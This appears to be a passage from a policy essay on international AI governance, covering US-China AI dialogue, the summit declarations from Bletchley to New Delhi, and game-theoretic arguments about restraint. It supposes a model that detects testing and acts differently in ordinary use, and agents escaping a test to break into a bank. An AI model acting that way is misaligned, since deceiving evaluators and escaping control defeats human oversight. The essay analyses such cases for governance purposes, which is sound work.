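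They also control things that frontier developers need, such as Dutch chip-printing machines and entry to the European market, but the signers mentioned neither. Nor did they promise to begin the incident reporting they asked for, although twenty governments could start sharing reports among themselves without permission from Washington or Beijing. Starting within a few months would be the simplest way to show that they follow the Call themselves.

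### The two main powers: one agreement, two records

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House recorded the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two versions match almost word for word, but the Americans wrote "SI" wherever the Chinese wrote "AI", and they dated the next exchange slightly differently.

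| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese government's version doesn't use it, and neither does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the bulletin from the state news agency, Xinhua.

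This does no harm while both know they mean the same thing, but it could later. The signers of the Statement on Superintelligence wanted a ban on AI much more powerful than today's. If a future text restricts "superintelligence", an American official could read the word as covering every chatbot, while a Chinese official could read it as covering nothing that exists yet. Anyone drafting for both governments would do better to describe what a system can do than to rely on that word.

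#### What counts as an incident

A more serious gap is that neither record defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be grave enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Suppose an American lab's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Nothing published so far settles whether Washington should call Beijing, or how soon. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, but says analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. That is a fair defence, since a channel is useful even before anyone has written rules for it.

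Chinese officials knew that the details were missing. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentator suggested an agenda, and a real commitment would need every item on it. The governments should first settle what a major risk is and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report one.

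#### Has the dialogue met?

The US-China AI dialogue has taken place once, by China's account. On 24 September, before the summit was over, the Chinese commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks in the United States, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This explains why both governments wrote of the "next" exchange. It was the first under the trade mechanism, but American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

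The November round is harder to trace. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman referred the question to the department responsible, as 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reports. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said Trump's coming trip to Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November a photo caption in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as set for that month. Neither Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks after it mention a session. The safest description for now is that the two sides held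 one exchange in September and that nobody has publicly confirmed a second.

#### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

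China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". That phrase is broad enough to include such an agreement, and nobody in Beijing appears to have contradicted Bessent. But a rule that only one party has announced is not common knowledge, and a Chinese general who wanted to ignore it could truthfully say that his government had never published it. In contrast, both governments recorded the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

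Bessent also gave the rule two scopes. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An AI system that picks targets for a single drone would break the first version but probably not the second. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

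The wider politics worked against cooperation. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the presidents hugged briefly but settled nothing on chips or export controls. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) had also listed technology competition among the questions left open in September. Bessent told CNBC that the competition had nothing to do with the military understanding. He could be right, because keeping a person in charge of a major attack does very little to reduce either side's lead.

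#### What each side wants the dialogue to become

Washington wants the talks to stay limited. In a post quoted by Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing wants the talks to contribute to a broader international effort. Asked whether talks between two countries were a sufficient framework for the world, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed in October that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

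Each country's position suits its own interests. The United States is ahead and has the most to lose from rules that others help to write, while China has many friends in the General Assembly and wants American chips. China's complaint about exclusive groups is also self-interested. When a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子), according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026). An agreement between only the United States and China would exclude the other 191 UN members, but it would include China.

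### Which developers each text covers

A rough measure of coverage is whether the home government of each leading developer accepted the text.

| Developers | Home state | UN resolutions of 2024 | Call for Control, first signers | US-China understandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | United States | Joined consensus | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | China | Joined consensus | No | Yes |
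| Mistral | France | Joined consensus | No, but the European Commission signed | No |
| Cohere | Canada | Joined consensus | Yes | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Joined consensus | Yes | No |

The resolutions and the US-China understandings cover all eight American and Chinese developers in the table, while the Call covers none. Google is a partial exception because much of its AI research happens in London, but Britain did not sign the Call either.

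The score makes the resolutions and the bilateral deal look better than they are because it doesn't account for what they call for. The resolutions cover every developer but make no specific request of any company training a frontier model. The US-China understandings call for the two governments to talk and to warn each other, but request nothing of companies. Only the leaders who signed the Call asked developers to do something before they deploy a model, and none of the eight developers is based in those leaders' countries.

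Even when a home government accepts the text, its companies aren't bound until someone passes the obligation on to them. China's government can do that quickly when it wants to. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so for now his agreement to talk is all that covers OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Starting broad or starting with the few

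The best reason to start with Washington and Beijing is that it could reduce the number of parties that must be sure of each other. In the earlier example, a lab had to be 71 per cent sure of a single rival, but about 92 per cent sure of each of four. If each government could answer for all its own companies, there would be two players instead of eight, and 71 per cent would be enough again. But a government that won't regulate its labs can't answer for them, so this advantage depends on domestic law that the United States does not have.

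Another way to decide who must sign is to ask, as Schelling did in 1973, how small a group can be and still gain from holding back while everyone outside carries on. Suppose that pacing is worth 10 to each lab if all of them pace, and that this value falls in proportion to the share of frontier capability outside the group. Each member of a group with share *s* then gets 10*s*, compared with 5 if everyone races, so members are better off once the group holds more than half of frontier capability. Each member gets 7 if the group holds 70 per cent, but only 0.2 if it holds 2 per cent, even if the group includes many countries.

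These numbers are invented, and the result depends on what the group is trying to prevent. If a single lab running recursive self-improvement could ruin things for everybody, the smallest useful group is every lab capable of running it. A warning system can start with two governments, and the line between them is useful even if India and France never join. So a drafter should decide what the text asks for before deciding who has to sign it.

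Relying on a few parties has problems too. The United States and China have the most opposed interests, and experiments on coordination suggest that even a small visible advantage for one side can wreck an otherwise obvious agreement. Their understandings also depend heavily on the good relationship between their two leaders. The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking similarly depended on two presidents, and it faded after one of them left office.

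A text with many signatories is harder for one new president to undo. It also reaches states that matter for reasons other than their AI labs, such as chipmaking or data centres, and states where the next strong developer may appear. Governments that helped to write a rule are less likely to see it as a way to keep them behind, which is what European biologists suspected of the American pause of 1974. But the least willing participant can hold out for weaker wording, as has happened at the AI summits.

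#### Counting coverage instead of heads

In some earlier treaties, a few powers drafted the text and then invited other states to sign. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and the treaty opened to all states the following year. This approach worked well in most respects, but France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992, and many states without nuclear weapons still resent a bargain that two powers drafted.

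The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a cleverer rule for taking effect. At least 11 parties had to ratify it, and together they had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. No party had to give up the chemicals first and hope that others followed, and small consumers could not bring the treaty into force by themselves.

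A non-binding text on AI could use the same idea. Governments or developers could promise to keep to a limit once the endorsers held, say, two-thirds of the computing power used to train frontier models. Signing early would be safe because the limit would not apply to anyone until enough rivals had joined. The endorsers would need an agreed estimate of that computing power, but developers closely guard information about how much they use.

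The threshold is also hard to set. At two-thirds, American companies might reach it alone, and they would not want to slow down while DeepSeek and Alibaba carried on. A higher threshold could give both the United States and China a veto. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty went further and required ratification by 44 named states. The United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

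It would make sense to group the requests by who has to take part. The signers of the Call can begin sharing incident reports now. A limit on training needs the United States and China, so it should wait until they join. The General Assembly could come last and spread a rule that the main builders already follow, instead of asking 163 delegations to come up with one.

The easiest next step for the United States and China is to repair what they have already agreed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Both governments could publish one sentence there on human control of military AI, identical in English and Chinese, without giving up anything they say they want to keep. This would also settle whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described.

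## Wording the purpose: the AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The hosts of the AI summits have had to find wording that dozens of governments could accept, whereas only two would have to agree if Trump and Xi published a sentence in Miami. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit ended with a non-binding declaration. TIME describes the series as originally a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI.

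A reader can look in these declarations for the three parts that the U.S. Army names (a purpose, key tasks and an end state), even though the declarations were not meant as military orders.

### The declarations read as statements of intent

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the short *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the more detailed *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024). The leaders also attached an annex to their declaration,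 the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which covers cooperation on research.

The Paris text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) and the New Delhi text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) have many more signatories and contain much less about danger.

| Text | Purpose | Tasks | End state | Typical verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
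| Bletchley | Understand and reduce severe risks from frontier AI | Build shared evidence, national risk policies and a research network | AI that is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible | Affirm, resolve, encourage |
| Seoul, leaders | Pursue safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Create or expand AI safety institutes and link them | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Affirm, support, strive |
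| Seoul, ministers | The same three goals, in more practical terms | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit; share testing methods | AI that benefits all, with its risks addressed | Recognise, plan, encourage |
| Paris | Serve the public interest and narrow digital divides | Start a public-interest AI platform and observatories on jobs and energy | AI that is sustainable for people and the planet | Have launched, underline, note |
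| New Delhi | Spread the benefits of AI | None assigned; a list of voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks | Benefits shared by humanity | Recognise, take note |

All five texts are longer than any of the military intent statements that Gary Klein collected. More importantly, the end states in the summit texts are harder to verify. An officer can tell whether a force holds a bridge, but two governments could keep disagreeing about whether AI is trustworthy yet.

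The verbs show how far the governments were willing to go. In the Bletchley declaration they "resolve" to do several things, which is close to a promise, but they also use "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times. On frontier risks, they resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Governments can spend years identifying and understanding risks without interfering with developers, and the words "as appropriate" leave them free to decide whether to act.

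The Seoul ministers recognised their "role to establish frameworks" for managing risk but did not say that they would establish any. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This task had a deadline, and it comes closer than any other in the five texts to an order that someone could carry out and someone else could check.

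In the New Delhi declaration, the governments "take note" six times and "recognize" six times. In UN practice, taking note of a document expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The governments use "we will" once, to say that they will "work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty".

### How the purpose moved with the host

The word "risk" occurs more than a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration, three times in the Seoul leaders' text, once in the Paris statement and not at all in the New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi text also omits "safety", though it has a paragraph on "security". Some of that change exists only in English, because Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*ānquán*), for both "safety" and "security".

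Each host chose its summit's name and guests for its own reasons. Britain invited about 100 people to an "AI Safety Summit". *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, says President Emmanuel Macron wanted to project optimism and attract investment. He hosted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that 300,000 people attended India's summit and calls it more of a trade show than a policy conference.

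It would be unfair to call all of this a decline. Singh (2026), of the Carnegie research network, argues that the New Delhi summit established diffusion and development as legitimate organising principles for AI cooperation, not concerns to take up after safety. Brookings adds that much of the world wants to use AI and fears that costs, regulation or unsuitable systems will shut it out. Most countries at a summit of 90 have different priorities from most at a summit of 28, and it is hard to see why the smaller group should set the purpose for everyone.

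But even if every change of purpose was reasonable, the series is hard to act on. An army drops its old intent when it receives a new one, whereas no government has withdrawn from Bletchley, and New Zealand joined it in October 2024, five months after Seoul. The United States has endorsed both Bletchley and New Delhi, so one American official could quote Bletchley on catastrophic harm to urge a developer to delay a model, while another could quote New Delhi on the "unprecedented potential" of wide-scale adoption to urge its release.

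The Seoul thresholds show that a task can be dropped when the summit's host changes. The ministers had set the Paris summit as their deadline, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and no new date for them. The governments there commended Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety. The New Delhi text does not name any earlier summit. A developer that had spent 2024 preparing to meet common thresholds would have learned that it could have waited until the summits turned to other subjects.

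Work that had its own staff fared better. The Seoul ministers had also looked forward to a full scientific report on the safety of advanced AI before the Paris summit, and the panel led by Yoshua Bengio published it shortly beforehand. Bengio presented a second report in New Delhi. The panel could continue its work because it did not need a new assignment from each summit host.

### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

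| Text | Endorsers | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, leaders | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, ministers | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

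Counts of the Paris signatories differ by one or two. CSIS counts 61, while the list from the Prime Minister of Canada has 60. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all endorsed the Bletchley declaration, are also missing from the Canadian list. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, says that several countries besides the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

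A British government spokesperson said the UK had not signed because the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough into the harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street cited "opportunity and security" and denied following the Americans, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). The government also said it agreed with much of the text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the statement for Britain to disagree with.

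The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft dated three days before the summit, offers a partial explanation. A footnote limits the statement to civil applications of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", which would have ruled out some of the national security questions that Britain wanted to cover. The explanation is only partial because Britain had written the Bletchley Declaration under what the footnote calls the same approach, and still included cyberattacks and biotechnology.

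The United States gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, and the shift in the US position since Seoul was largely due to the change of government.

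The French could not easily have redrafted the Paris statement to satisfy both Britain and the United States. Britain found it too vague and wanted more about global governance, but the United States already objected to specific parts of the text, and any addition on governance would have given it another reason to refuse. The Future of Life Institute also found the statement too vague and urged countries not to sign.

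### What had changed by New Delhi

A year later both countries endorsed the Indian text. The same American administration had refused in Paris, so the wording or the circumstances must explain the change.

The Paris text refers to human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, UN resolutions and the UN's planned dialogue on AI governance. The New Delhi text mentions none of these. Instead, it contains two assurances about respect for national laws and sovereignty, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris text.

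At the summit, the White House science adviser attacked most of what the Indian drafters had left out. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He welcomed the progress from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected it might be cosmetic. He also told other countries that putting their people first did not mean joining "purely symbolic" international efforts. Common Dreams' *US opposes AI rules* reasonably but wrongly took the speech as a sign that the United States would stay out. Brookings infers that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation even while it opposes binding rules and new institutions.

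The circumstances may have mattered as much as the wording. In the same week, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains. It also signed a joint declaration with the United States favouring an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). After that, it would have been odd and discourteous for the United States to refuse the host's main text, especially since the text contained no demands.

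Britain's change is harder to explain. The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026) said that the British delegation would focus on growth, jobs and public services, which fits the New Delhi text well. But Britain's complaint about the Paris text applies even more to the New Delhi text, which has nothing on global governance and only a short passage on security. The British government does not seem to have explained the change. Britain has been on the same side as the United States at all four summits. This does not show that it was following Washington, but its decision in 2026 does not follow from the reasons it gave in 2025.

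#### How many endorsed it

Press reports give totals of 88, 89, 91 and 92 endorsers for the New Delhi declaration. The totals differ almost entirely because countries kept joining, as India's official lists show.

- On 21 February the government announced 88 endorsers, as News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) records. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, broke this down into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).
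- A list published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 names, including Bangladesh.
- On 24 February the total reached 91 with Costa Rica and Guatemala, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs adds Colombia, which makes 92.

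The best figure is therefore 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU", which matches the 24 February total if the UN agency is left out.

Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the text within the same few days, as did Iran and Israel, so it is unlikely that it commits any of them to much.

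#### Names added, words unchanged

Governments had settled the wording before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that it sent to its members' delegations on 10 February, nine days before the date on the adopted text. The two differ only in small corrections, such as "foster" for "fostering", and in the list of endorsers, where the draft had three placeholder countries called A, B and C.

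India expected to release the declaration on Friday 20 February but held it back for a day to collect more signatures. Vaishnaw told reporters that there was already "huge consensus" and that the government was only trying to get as many endorsers as possible. The drafters of the Paris statement also made few late changes. Between 7 February and the summit, they replaced a sentence about mapping existing AI governance with one that only notes discussions elsewhere.

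Officials exchange drafts of a declaration in the weeks before a summit, so what people said at the New Delhi summit could not affect the text. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint from Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute that delegates in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Anyone who wants to influence a declaration needs to reach those officials while they are drafting it, not the ministers who announce it.

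### Vague words or precise ones

The drafter of a common purpose has to choose between more signatures and clearer guidance. More governments will sign a vague text because each can keep its own reading, and some will refuse a text precise enough to help people decide what to do.

Diplomats have long defended deliberate vagueness, which they call constructive ambiguity. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China, but does not say whether it agrees. This vagueness kept the talks from ending and helped the two countries work together for decades. A summit host could similarly argue that a weak text keeps the United States and China in the same process, where they can agree on something stronger after the next accident.

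Vague wording can also keep a text from going out of date. At Bletchley, governments defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, even cheap models now qualify, but the definition still works if "today" means the day someone reads the declaration. The drafters may not have noticed this ambiguity.

Ambiguous wording causes problems when somebody has to act on it. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without the word "the" before "territories". The omission helped the Council adopt the resolution unanimously, but governments have argued ever since about whether it means all of the territories or only some. The ambiguity postponed the dispute, but then allowed each side to claim that the Council had agreed with its position.

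Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the vague wording in New Delhi hides a choice the governments made. She told AFP that American support, after the refusal in Paris, showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved". It seems right, at least, that a text leaving every decision to the companies suits those that are ahead, whatever the governments intended. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, similarly criticizes New Delhi for providing principles but no way to hold anyone to account.

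#### What a signature reveals

The earlier two-lab game helps show when precision is worth the risk. In that game, lab A should pace only if it is at least 71 per cent sure that lab B will too. Suppose A starts out 60 per cent sure. If the text is so vague that B would sign it whatever B planned to do, B's signature is no evidence of B's plans, so A stays at 60 per cent and races.

Now suppose the text is precise. Four in five labs that mean to pace would sign it, and only one in five labs that mean to race. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, A's confidence after B signs is

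0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%

and A paces. If B refuses, A's confidence falls to about 27 per cent. A would have raced anyway, so it has lost nothing by asking.

The answer changes if A starts at 75 per cent confidence, which is just enough for it to pace. A signature would raise that to 92 per cent without changing what A does, but a refusal would lower it to 43 per cent, and A would race. So a precise text is most useful among rivals who do not yet trust each other enough to hold back. If they trust each other just enough, asking for a precise promise could reveal doubts that end their restraint. Frontier developers and their governments look much more like the first case.

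These numbers are invented, and a real state can refuse to sign for innocent reasons, as Britain may have done in Paris. But the example still shows why 92 endorsements can change a rival's expectations so little.

#### Vague about reasons, precise about acts

China is absent from the most precise text, the Seoul ministers' statement, but this does not prove that precision drives rivals away. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that a smaller group had already met without China at Bletchley to discuss tests with companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The same ten countries and the EU later issued the Seoul leaders' declaration. China may have been outside that group because of who was invited, rather than how the texts were worded.

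The Bletchley Declaration is better evidence of what rivals will accept. The United States and China both endorsed its sentence on catastrophic harm, which is blunt by diplomatic standards. They could do so because the declaration, though precise about the danger, was vague about what signatories should do about it.

A declaration would probably guide developers better if its drafters left the reasons broad and bargained hardest over what triggers a developer's duty and what the developer must do first. Governments do not need to agree on why a particular act matters. One may fear a catastrophe, another a commercial scandal and a third a foreign company's power over its hospitals, and all three could want developers to report the same event.

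### One case: a model that evades its tests

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and discovers that it can tell when it is being tested. The model refuses dangerous requests during tests but carries out some of them in ordinary use. The safety results are therefore much less reliable than the developer thought, and a competitor is due to release a similar model next month.

The Bletchley Declaration gives the developer a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing. Governments also encourage it to be open about its plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, particularly to prevent "issues of control". The developer could reasonably conclude that it should investigate and tell somebody, but the declaration does not specify whom to tell or whether to postpone the release. The developer's government has agreed to develop testing tools and cooperate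 with other governments, but has no specific duty to warn them about this model.

The Seoul leaders' text is less useful. It recognises the developer's responsibility in general terms and refers to the safety commitments that companies made at the same summit.

The Seoul ministers came close to describing this case. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks through a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including by deception, and wanted governments to work with developers on safeguards such as "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". A developer that has just found that its model deceives testers can infer that it should not release the model until people can oversee it properly. Its government can infer that it should promote an outside evaluation and share what it learns through its AI safety institute.

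The Seoul ministers wrote of risks that would be severe without "appropriate" safeguards, but they did not set the thresholds that were supposed to settle which risks those are. Without them, a developer under commercial pressure could add a filter, call it appropriate and release the model on time. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the thresholds as the meeting's main achievement and listed evasion of human oversight as a risk they could cover.

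The developer would learn from the Paris statement that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". Governments there promised to keep addressing one specific risk, the risk to the integrity of information. They also promised to continue work on transparency. That promise might cover the developer's discovery, but it includes no instructions for the developer.

The New Delhi text would leave the decision entirely to the developer, since governments there recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also described a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, but benchmarks are not much help with a model that has learned to recognise them. Several leading companies made separate voluntary commitments in New Delhi, but these cover AI usage statistics and testing in more languages and cultures, so they don't help here either.

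| Text | What the developer can infer | What its government can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Investigate, and be open about its plans | Develop testing tools; cooperate as appropriate |
| Seoul, leaders | It has a particular responsibility | Support its safety institute |
| Seoul, ministers | Do not release the model without real human oversight | Promote outside evaluation; share testing methods |
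| Paris | Nothing specific | Continue work on transparency |
| New Delhi | Use its own judgement | Nothing specific |

An American developer's government has endorsed both the most useful text in the table and the least useful. China's government never endorsed the most useful one, so for a Chinese developer the best text its government has endorsed is the Bletchley Declaration.

Adding one sentence to any of the five declarations would have made a large difference: "A developer that finds its model behaving differently during testing will tell its home government before releasing it." This specifies what triggers the commitment and what the developer must do first. It would also burden American and Chinese developers about equally, since neither would have to reveal anything to a foreign power. Governments could sign it for different reasons. But nearly every model behaves a little differently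 during testing, so developers would still need to know how large a difference they must report.

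## Attaching a limit that rivals can recognise

How large a difference in behaviour a developer must report is a question of degree. Thomas Schelling thought that rivals who cannot negotiate openly rarely settle such questions. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, and again in *Arms and Influence* (1966), he looked at limits that enemies kept in wartime without signing anything. The enemies tended to stop at a focal point marked by a difference of kind, such as no gas or no nuclear weapons.

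### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

Germany, Britain and the United States all held stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but none used it on the battlefields of Europe. Schelling noted that other rules were possible, such as using gas only against soldiers, only when defending, or only after a warning. One of these might have suited both sides better, but each side could only guess which rule the other would follow, and a wrong guess at the start might have ended all restraint. Both sides could guess "no gas" because the rule was so simple.

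The rule was also easy to check, since troops under a gas attack know it without inspectors. And nobody could break it just a little. Schelling illustrated the trouble with softer rules by describing a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, then goes slightly deeper. No step is much worse than the one his parents just allowed, and soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

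The Korean War had similar limits. Nobody used nuclear weapons, and American bombers attacking the bridges over the Yalu, the river between Korea and China, had orders to hit only the Korean end. Schelling thought a limit on the size of nuclear weapons, or on their targets, would have been much harder to keep.

Some strategists in the 1950s argued that a small nuclear weapon was just an efficient bomb and should be treated like a large conventional one. Schelling accepted the physical comparison but answered that nuclear weapons were different because everyone had come to think of them as different, and that using even a small one would destroy that expectation. A limit can therefore be somewhat arbitrary and still hold, but it helps if people have respected it for years, and no limit on AI has that history yet.

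Rivals also need a reason to stop at the line. Japan used gas against China, which could not reply in kind.

### Dangers with a known edge, and without one

Fear of a shared disaster might supply that reason. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each, and could keep them or pay them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool returned 5 cents to each player in the group. Each player also had a separate fund and would lose €15 of it if the pool fell short of a threshold.

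Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. In some sessions the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. In others they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely.

When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, even though half of those groups did not know exactly how large it would be. When players did not know the threshold, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that they were certain to miss it, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of the loss. Contributing 200 chips would have made a group safe, but none of those 20 groups can have contributed more than 120.

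These failing groups started by proposing high targets, but they pledged less than the targets required and then paid less than they had pledged. Groups that knew the threshold paid close to what they had pledged.

The players' payoffs explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else has paid a full share. A player who keeps back one €1 chip saves 95 cents, since contributing it would have returned 5 cents, but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. If the threshold could instead be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, keeping the chip raises the chance of disaster by only one in a hundred, an expected loss of 15 cents. The player then gains 80 cents on average by keeping it, and the other nine can work this out too.

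In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges. If the range is *w* chips wide, keeping one chip back costs an expected €15/*w*, so cheating starts to pay once *w* exceeds 15/0.95, or about 16 chips. Behaviour did change sharply around such a dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was smaller and almost never did when it was larger. Halving a large uncertainty may therefore achieve nothing if the range stays above the line, and a further small reduction that crosses it may then change behaviour sharply.

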